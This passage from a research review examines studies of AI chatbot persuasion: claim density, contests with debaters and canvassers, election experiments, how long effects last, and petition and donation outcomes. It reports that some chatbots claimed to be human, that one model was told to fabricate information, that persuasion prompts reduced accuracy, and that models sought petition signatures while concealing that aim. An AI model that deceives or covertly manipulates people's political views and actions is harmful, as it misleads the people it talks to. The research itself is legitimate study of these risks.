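Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (interval 0.23 to 0.38). With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. At 0.30 points each, 15 more claims would add 4.5 points. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

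The researchers assigned prompts at random but not claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make a model sound more confident or write more. Reward modelling added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, so the reward model must have been selecting mostly for something other than the number of claims.

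Two later studies support a version of the claim-density explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting how much the AI could write reduced its effect to the level of human persuaders. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of qualities such as empathy did not show the same drop. Human persuaders who made more claims also did better. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, even when it wasn't the information they lacked. The same approach failed on a program that responded only to relevant facts. People may therefore be persuaded by the impression of a well-supported case as well as by what they learn.

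### The loss of accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings. It scored 81% of claims above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate. But the changes that increased persuasion generally lowered the share of accurate claims.

| Change | Persuasion (scale points) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
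|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward modelling, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama3.1-405B to make things up | −0.73 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

The information prompt had a similar effect on accuracy. It cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the two experiments that tested it. A participant who gets 25 claims at 62% accuracy receives about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 from 10 claims at 78%. That is roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

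The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, a larger number of inaccurate ones didn't predict a larger effect. Telling a model to fabricate information didn't help either, but this is a weak test of lying because the instruction raised the inaccurate share by only 2.5 percentage points. More likely, a model pressed to produce many facts runs short of ones it knows well and makes more errors. If so, correcting a persuader's errors might make it more honest without making it much less effective.

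### The best combination

To estimate what all these methods could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of language model, training, prompt and personalisation. They picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, then measured the actual effect in those conversations. The prediction for each conversation came from a version of the statistical model fitted to other data, so they weren't simply selecting conversations that happened to go well.

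The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all the conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points (26.5 in the preprint), compared with 15.2. Someone who disagreed and started at 25 would on average end up around the midpoint of the scale. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in these conditions, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

The main text gives no interval for the 15.9 figure, and 500 conversations is a small sample by this study's standards. The figure also comes from the best of the combinations the researchers tested in early 2025, so it isn't an upper limit.

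### A higher ceiling or a faster approach

If persuasion had a fixed limit not far above these results, each method should add less as the persuader gets better. Reward modelling fits this pattern, adding 2.32 points for the weaker models and 0.63 for the stronger ones. A limit might also explain why GPT-5 with the plain prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the information prompt both reached about 20 percentage points in the benchmark, but the standard errors are large enough for this to be a coincidence.

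Other results suggest the opposite. The information prompt helped the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more than it helped the older, less persuasive GPT-4o. The gains also seem to add up. The March 2025 GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, and adding the separate average gains from the information prompt (2.29), reward modelling (0.80) and personalisation (0.43) gives 15.3, close to the 15.9 measured for the best combinations. This sum is rough because the averages come from different conditions, and O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that the effects of combined techniques need not add up, but it shows no sign that the methods weaken each other. The 15.9-point effect is also well above the 12-point ceiling proposed for single messages, so that ceiling, if it exists, applies to single messages and not to AI persuasion in general.

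If information is the main mechanism, there must be a limit. At a constant 0.30 points per claim, someone at the midpoint would agree completely after 167 more claims. At 22.5 claims every nine minutes, that would take a little over an hour, which is not believable. Later claims must have less effect than earlier ones, as in the Bayesian account of campaign effects. The limit would then depend on how many relevant arguments the person hasn't heard and how long they are willing to keep reading. Better training and prompts would bring people to that limit sooner, while a new issue, or a persuader able to invent convincing evidence, would raise it.

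The training methods in these experiments were also fairly simple. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the persuading model. After each turn, they rewarded it according to how a simulated listener's beliefs had shifted, which they estimated from the listener's internal probabilities. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained one. But both figures come from simulated listeners, and the model may have learned to exploit weaknesses that people don't share.

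## Trials of AI against human persuaders and campaign advertisements

People have trained and competed to persuade for as long as there have been courts and elections, so the best human persuaders are an obvious place to look for a ceiling. If these champions already persuade nearly as well as anyone could in a short conversation, an AI system could match them but not beat them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most thorough tests, the four experiments that Clark summarised. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran them between October 2025 and May 2026. The revised paper covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

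### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. A website then randomly matched each participant with an AI system, a human persuader or a control chatbot that discussed nonpolitical topics. The median persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human. The AI systems were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all given the information prompt that had worked best in the group's earlier study.

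To find people who could beat the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited three groups of skilled persuaders. For the first, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth. The second was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The third group came from a British canvassing firm, and its typical member had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The best persuader in each group won £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI.

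| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

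The intervals around the leads extend about 1.5 points either way, so none of them comes near zero. (The last lead compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. The others use the AI's average over all three experiments, which was about 12.9 points.)

The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero.

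To check whether any individual matched the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates was above the AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. Skill also seems to vary little within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 such debaters would have an effect of about 10.5 points (8.3 + 3.2 × 0.7), still below the AI's. These figures are rough because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. That is too few to separate skill from luck, so the method pulls individual estimates towards the group average.

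The AI did best with people who disagreed. Among participants who began opposed, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting the position, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups. The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

The format was harder for the human persuaders than real text campaigning would be, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing until the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, whereas a friend or a family doctor starts with trust. The experiments didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, any of whom might do better than debaters.

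### The tie at human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted version of the AI, with messages averaging 55 words and delays averaging 92 seconds. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

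This suggests that the AI's advantage comes mainly from writing more, rather than from choosing better words or reading the other person better. Given the same time and space as a champion debater, it didn't come out ahead. Multiplying average message length by average turns, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the coached debaters about 280, so the AI wrote about seven times as much text for about 1.4 times the effect.

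The researchers think factual claims explain the rest. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a log scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

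The claim counts don't fully explain the tie, though. The 54% increase after coaching amounted to only about 1.6 extra claims, so the debaters must have gone from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. They matched a restricted AI that made more than twice as many. Either the debaters persuaded more per claim, or the limits hurt the AI in some way besides reducing its claims. Consistent with this, a regression on the full sample that adjusts for the number of claims puts human persuaders 1.4 points ahead of the AI, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. The experiment also can't separate the effects of message length and speed, because it changed both together.

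If the AI's advantage comes from volume, how much people can read may limit it. The AI gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37, or about 2.6 points each time the number of claims doubled. At that rate, 74 claims would add another 2.6 points, but participants would have to read nearly 600 words per reply. Beyond some length people will skim or leave, and writing faster would not help.

The lead may also depend on debaters having to type. Spread over 14 minutes, 1,900 words is about 136 words a minute, close to an ordinary speaking pace. A debater who spoke instead of typing could deliver as many words, though few people could recall 37 relevant facts while doing so. The experiments didn't include speech.

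### Donations to charity

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for donations to the charity Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

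Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence (interval 1.5 to 11.6) and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence (interval 16.6 to 26.0). The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence. Clark's summary, which predates the revision, gives 10.8 pence. People who talked to the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to donate than people who talked to a canvasser, and the donors among them gave about 13 pence more than the canvassers' donors.

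The canvassers were raising money for a charity their firm knew well, so unfamiliarity with the subject doesn't explain their defeat. But participants were giving from a bonus of at most £1 that they had just received, which is much easier than setting up a monthly payment or changing one's vote. The canvassers also had to type, though most of their experience was presumably in talking to people.

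### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Campaigns mostly buy advertisements, so advertisements are the more practical benchmark for a political persuader. In the 2025 study that included the college-fees trial, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. The study had two experiments with 10,417 people in total.

The first trial compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The researchers chose the video because it had been unusually persuasive in earlier research. Averaged over three questions on five-point scales, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349, a difference well within chance. Their effects were still similar five weeks later. The chatbot told half of its participants that it was human, which made no difference to its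 effect.

The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues: college fees, the minimum wage and which bathrooms transgender people may use. The chatbot typically wrote 281 words in a conversation. Chatbots and advertisements won over the same share of people, but the advertisements did slightly better on the five-step scale, by 0.059 of a step (standard error 0.025), or about 1.5 points out of 100.

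Most early comparisons found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (interval −0.048 to 0.093). If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference is half a point, and the upper end of the interval is a little over two points.

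The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues adds less independent evidence than its size suggests, because nearly half of its participants came from the two experiments by Chen and colleagues. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages instead of conversations, and five used models from the GPT-3 generation. The search for studies ended in May 2025. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular kind of persuader well. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences with a statistical model that included the type of AI, the format and the topic. It estimated that conversations were more persuasive than single messages, but also that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4. Because it estimated six quantities from only 12 results, it probably fitted noise.

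Chatbots beat advertisements in the benchmark that Chen, Kalla and Le published in March 2026. In August 2025, they randomly assigned 12,988 Americans to an issue and then to a chatbot, an advertisement or a placebo. On college fees, the four chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a 30-to-60-second advertisement raised it by 13.5. The standard errors were about one point, so the gap is too large to be chance.

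The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so Chen, Kalla and Le used the result from their earlier trial, where the advertisement had gained 9.7 points. They reweighted that result to match the new participants, which cut it to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the reweighting, the chatbots' lead would have been about 4 points instead of nearly 8. The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and tested newer models but no advertisements.

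On average, the newer models did little better than the older Claude chatbot on either issue, so they may not have won because they were more persuasive. The new verdict depends at least as much on how the advertisements performed as on the models. The small difference between the chatbots also counts against the idea that volume explains everything, since those in August 2025 typically wrote 614 words, more than twice as many as the older one, though their instructions differed too.

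The companies' models ranked in a fairly stable order. The minimum-wage results are the clearest, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points.

| Company's models | August 2025 | Gain (percentage points) | November 2025 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
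| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

Chen, Kalla and Le concluded that Claude is the most persuasive and Grok the least, with GPT and Gemini in between. The evidence that Claude ranks first is stronger than the evidence that Grok ranks last, because GPT-4.1 fell below Grok on the minimum wage in August. When they combined both issues and both directions of argument for November, Claude gained 18.7 points and Grok 11.8, but the standard errors grew to between 3 and 5 points. Even Grok beat the advertisements in August, so a campaign's choice of chatbot matters less than its choice between a chatbot and an advertisement.

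### Candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland

These results concern policies, but the campaign trials mostly concern candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in each of three national elections. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their elections in 2025. Each person in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model told to stay respectful and factual, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

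*AI chatbots can sway voters*, from Science in Poland, reports that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. It describes these effects as about four times as strong as those of advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The average advertisement in the 2016 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck moved opinion by about 1.2 points out of 100, which would make the chatbots two or three times as strong. Both ratios compare different participants in different years, and the chatbot effects are only for voters who favoured the other candidate.

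Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table gives the difference in each candidate's support between people who talked to that candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
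| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures combine the effects of two opposing chatbots, so each chatbot alone had a smaller effect. After the conversation, support for Harris had risen by 2.1 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump had risen by 1.4 points among people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

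David Rand, one of the researchers, gave a likely reason for the smaller American effect in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Harris and Trump were both very well known, and American news coverage had saturated voters with information about them, while Canadian campaigns begin shortly before the vote. That fits the Bayesian account of campaign effects, in which each new fact moves people less when they already know many. Another result from Canada fits it too. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts, the gain for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. Scientific American reported that the largest shift came in an experiment with only about 500 people, who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject voters would have known far less about than Trump.

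The Canadian experiment took place in the last week before the election, so the explanation can't simply be that people stop listening near polling day. Seeing party names beside the candidates didn't prevent people from changing their choice either. Rand's explanation remains untested, though. Poilievre had led his party since 2022, yet the chatbot supporting him did at least as well as the one supporting Carney, who had entered electoral politics only in the year of the election. Canadians and Poles may also be less attached to their parties than Americans are, and the experiments can't separate the effect of weak attachment from that of a lack of information.

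### Squaring these results with the campaign trials

AI conversations moved opinion by about 13 points, while campaign contact late in an American general election had about zero effect on votes. Part of the gap comes from the design of the AI experiments, in which researchers paid people for their attention and questioned them minutes after the conversation. Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

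In the same experiments, professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points in a paid text chat about policy, and an advertisement moved opinion on college fees by 13.5 percentage points. Neither canvassing nor advertising has come close to such effects on candidate choice in an American presidential campaign. The paid setting and the choice of issue must therefore account for much of the difference between experimental and campaign results, since they raise the effects of human persuasion too.

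Attention alone can't explain the zero, since Working America's canvassers had voters' attention too. The kind of choice also matters. The AI experiment closest to the canvassers' task dealt with the American election, where one chatbot changed stated votes by 1.4 or 2.1 points immediately afterwards. If those effects faded as much as the college-fees effect that Chen and colleagues followed for five weeks, about 0.8 or 1.2 points would remain. Both figures fall within the interval around Kalla and Broockman's best estimate for personal contact near an election, which was 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66). The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible for well-known candidates in a presidential race, even though one seems to show strong persuasion and the other none.

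For other choices, an AI's effect depends on whether its advantage multiplies what a human persuader can achieve or adds a fixed amount to it. In the canvasser experiment, the AI's effect was almost twice the canvassers', a difference of about 6 points. If the advantage is a multiple, an AI would gain almost nothing in a race where human canvassers gain almost nothing, whereas a fixed addition of 6 points would decide most competitive elections. The American candidate results suggest a multiple, because the chatbots there gained much less than 6 points. But a multiple would give an AI larger gains in Canada and Poland, and probably in races where voters know little about the candidates, because persuasion has larger effects there.

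None of these experiments counted ballots. A direct test would repeat Working America's design in a live campaign, with a placebo conversation and later surveys, and add a group of voters who talk to a chatbot instead of a canvasser.

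## Whether the effects last and lead to action

Most of the AI trials measured only people's opinions, minutes after the conversation. A change of opinion that fades within a week won't affect votes in an election a month away, and many changes of opinion never lead to action.

### How much of the effect remains

An experiment on conspiracy theories raised expectations that AI persuasion would last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than it did among people who talked to the AI about something neutral. The researchers asked again after ten days and two months and found no detectable fading. The estimated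 change from the end of the conversation to the two-month survey was 0.03 points (interval −2.24 to 2.31).

In September 2026, the researchers corrected the study's data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected abstract lists 2,044 believers with complete answers, down from 2,190, but still reports that belief in the conspiracies fell by about 20% and that the drop remained two months later.

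The immediate effect has also replicated. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect held when the researchers disclosed the AI's aim, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning. But the experiments measured belief straight after the conversation, so they support the size of the original effect, not its duration.

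Effects on policy opinions fade faster. In the conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in one set of conversations, and 42% in another that covered more issues. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot's effect on immigration policy opinions fell from 0.363 to 0.206 on a five-point scale after five weeks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

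| Subject | Persuader | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | about 100% |
| Immigration policy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Immigration policy | three-minute video | 5 weeks | 56% |
| British policies | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| British policies | several AI models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| British policies | human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

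Given the standard errors, the 57% could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 75%, so the two results at about one month may not differ. The rows for human persuaders show no clear sign that AI's effects last longer. The video's effect lasted as well as the chatbot's, and the estimate for human persuaders after ten months is too uncertain to distinguish 5% from 14%. The AI still led by 1.5 points then (0.5 to 2.4) because its initial effect was larger.

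The fading also seems to slow down. If a 12.9-point effect lost 60% of what remained every month, only about 0.001 points would be left after ten months (12.9 × 0.4¹⁰), but 1.9 points remained. A small part of the effect may be close to permanent, although this comparison combines figures from different studies and models.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in policy views because conspiracy beliefs depend on factual claims that a single piece of evidence can refute, while a view on taxation also depends on values. People also keep hearing both sides of a policy debate after the experiment ends. Both explanations are guesses, since these studies differ in many ways besides their subject.

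Other follow-ups are too short or too small to add much. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no fading after 14 days among 400 people, but its uncertainty interval includes a loss of about half the effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger effect on moral judgements after two weeks than at first, but with only about 50 people, that increase could easily be chance.

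### Missing participants and repeated questions

A follow-up survey measures only the people who come back. In the five-week survey by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of 5,198 people (66%) came back, and the effect among them was 0.206, or 57% of the immediate effect. If everyone else had reverted to their original opinion, the effect across the whole sample would be 0.206 × 0.66, or about 0.135, which is 37% of the immediate effect. Costello and colleagues made the same assumption about the 14% of people who missed their follow-up, and still found an effect of 12.7 points.

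Dropout distorts the results more when it differs between groups. If people whom the AI annoyed are the least likely to return, those who remain in the treatment group will look more persuaded than the whole group was, even if the same number of people left the control group for other reasons.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested AI conversations about conspiracy theories in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both experiments, the conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. But in the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with three from the unrelated chat and none from a group that read a list of facts.

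The researchers counted every dropout as unchanged. They also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far selective dropout could distort a result. The method removes answers from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have lost the same share. Removing the highest answers gives one end of the range, and removing the lowest gives the other. The range for belief in people's own theories excluded zero, so dropouts alone can't explain that effect.

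One or two months later, the researchers asked the same people about other conspiracy theories, to see whether the scepticism had spread. It apparently had after the Trump experiment, as people who had talked to the debunking AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. It lowered belief in popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points (interval 0.1 to 6.6), but when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who had rarely returned, the estimate fell to 2.3 points, which could be chance.

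Repeated questioning may also make the effect look more durable than it is. Participants answer the same question before the conversation, just after it, and again at the follow-up. Control participants answer it equally often, so comparing the groups should cancel out any general drift caused by being asked, but not the effect of wanting to be consistent. Someone who said just after the conversation that they now doubted a theory may remember that answer ten days later and repeat it. A study could test for this by skipping the question just after the conversation for a random half of participants.

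After ten months, participants are less likely to be telling researchers what they want to hear, or to be keeping their answers consistent, since few would remember where they had put a slider. The 1.9 points that remained are therefore better evidence of real persuasion, point for point, than the 12.9 measured immediately. However, the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and 2,782 people answered it, about 69% of the original participants. Return rates were similar for those who had talked to AI and to humans, and the AI's lead persisted under both reweighting and bounds analysis.

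### Petitions and donations

Attitudes can shift without anyone acting on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what people did. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults. Each person talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling. In the other groups, the researchers instructed the AI to get the person to sign one of eight real petitions without revealing that aim. The causes included proportional representation, protecting trees and ending child poverty.

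To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. When they could switch money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation. In a tedious task where each click raised 3 pence, they made only 2.3 more clicks. That difference depended partly on the child-poverty petition, and with that petition excluded it could have been chance.

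The effect on signing was seven points larger in the second experiment, which used instructions designed to produce action. More than half of that increase probably came from other changes, such as newer models and different petitions. One of the instructions, to give facts about the issue, had also been used in the first experiment, and its effect still rose from about 12 points to 16.2.

### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

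The conversations changed both opinions and behaviour on average, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

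Correlations based on so few points are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate link between the two kinds of effect is possible. The evidence on facts is stronger because it shows a difference in how the effects arise. How much people said they had learned was closely correlated with a combination's effect on opinion (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but not with its effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures.

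A likely explanation is that the AI changed some people's opinions, which political scientists call persuasion, and got others to act on opinions they already held, which they call mobilisation. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on behaviour among people who had. An opponent who moves from strong to mild disagreement raises the average opinion but still won't sign, while a supporter may sign without any change of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for this split only after seeing the data, but they checked that it did not arise simply because supporters' ratings were already too high to rise much.

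This weakens the case for using opinion experiments to predict what an AI could get people to do. The advantages of larger models, better training and more facts were all measured on opinion and may not carry over to action. A model with an unimpressive effect on opinion could still be good at turning out people who agree with it, though mobilisation is also limited by the number of sympathisers who have not yet acted.

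Mobilisation also depends less on lasting effects, because a signature stays on the petition after the enthusiasm has gone. In the donation contest with professional canvassers, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time, but the charity still had the money from the first round. An effect on someone's vote has to last until polling day, so a persuader would do better to make contact just before people vote.

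### Eight strategies with similar results

The second petition experiment compared eight sets of instructions. Some told the AI to stir emotion, to get people to imagine regretting not acting, or to lead them through small commitments towards a larger one. All eight raised signing by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and escalating commitments raised it by 20.6. A combined strategy, which let the AI choose among all the techniques, had the largest effect. The effects on support for the petition varied proportionally more, from 0.02 to 0.25 of a standard deviation.

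The narrow range might mean that all the strategies were approaching the same limit on how many people will sign after a short chat. If the techniques' effects added up, the combined strategy should have done much better than any single technique, but it beat the best one by only 2.5 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, each estimate has a standard error of up to about two points, so even that gap could be due to chance.

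A simpler explanation is that all eight strategies had a capable AI spend several minutes on one cause and ask the person to sign. If that request accounts for most of the effect, the choice of technique will make little difference, whatever the limit is. The experiment varied only the instructions, the model and the petition. To find a limit, researchers would need to vary how long the AI talks to people or how often it asks, and see whether signing stops rising. Hackenburg and colleagues drew a different practical lesson, that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle.

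### Costly acts, long relationships and repeated contact

The actions in these experiments were easy and safe. Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email, and the donations came out of small bonuses. Nobody risked a job, broke a law or defied an employer because an AI had asked. People may resist requests to do those things far more strongly, so a gain of 20 points on a petition is not a reliable estimate of how many more people an AI could persuade to join a strike or a mutiny.

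Participants also had no prior relationship with the AI in any of the experiments, so the experiments can't show whether a companion chatbot would gain influence over months or whether its user would learn to discount its opinions.

Repeated contact matters most for whether persuasion has a ceiling, and the follow-up surveys can be used to estimate roughly how its effects might add up. Suppose an AI talks to someone about the same issue once a month, and each conversation adds 12.9 points.

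- If 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, the total just after a conversation approaches 12.9 / (1 − 0.4), or 21.5 points, and never passes it.
- If each conversation instead leaves 1.9 points permanently, the lasting part alone reaches about 23 points after a year and keeps climbing until the scale runs out.

Both totals are probably too high because the AI would run short of new facts. The experiments on repeated media exposure were too small to show how quickly the gains shrink. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, many participants had several conversations, but each conversation within an experiment was about a different issue. Its researchers say future experiments should test, among other things, repeated conversations, larger donations and choices between candidates.

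## How many people persuasion reaches outside experiments

Outside paid studies, most people scroll past political advertisements, delete campaign texts or never see either. An AI that moves people's opinions by 13 points in conversation would change public opinion very little if only one person in a hundred talked to it.

### Reach varies more than skill

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach is the main limit on mass persuasion, because audience size varies far more than persuasiveness does. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely that many times as persuasive as an average one. An ordinary message will therefore usually have more effect if it reaches a huge audience than a highly persuasive message seen by a typical number of people.

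The experiments fit this claim. By a rough estimate from Swayable's archive of campaign tests, the best of 1,000 presidential advertisements would be a little over twice as persuasive as the average one. AI systems had almost twice the effect of professional canvassers. Both gains are much smaller than a tenfold difference in audience.

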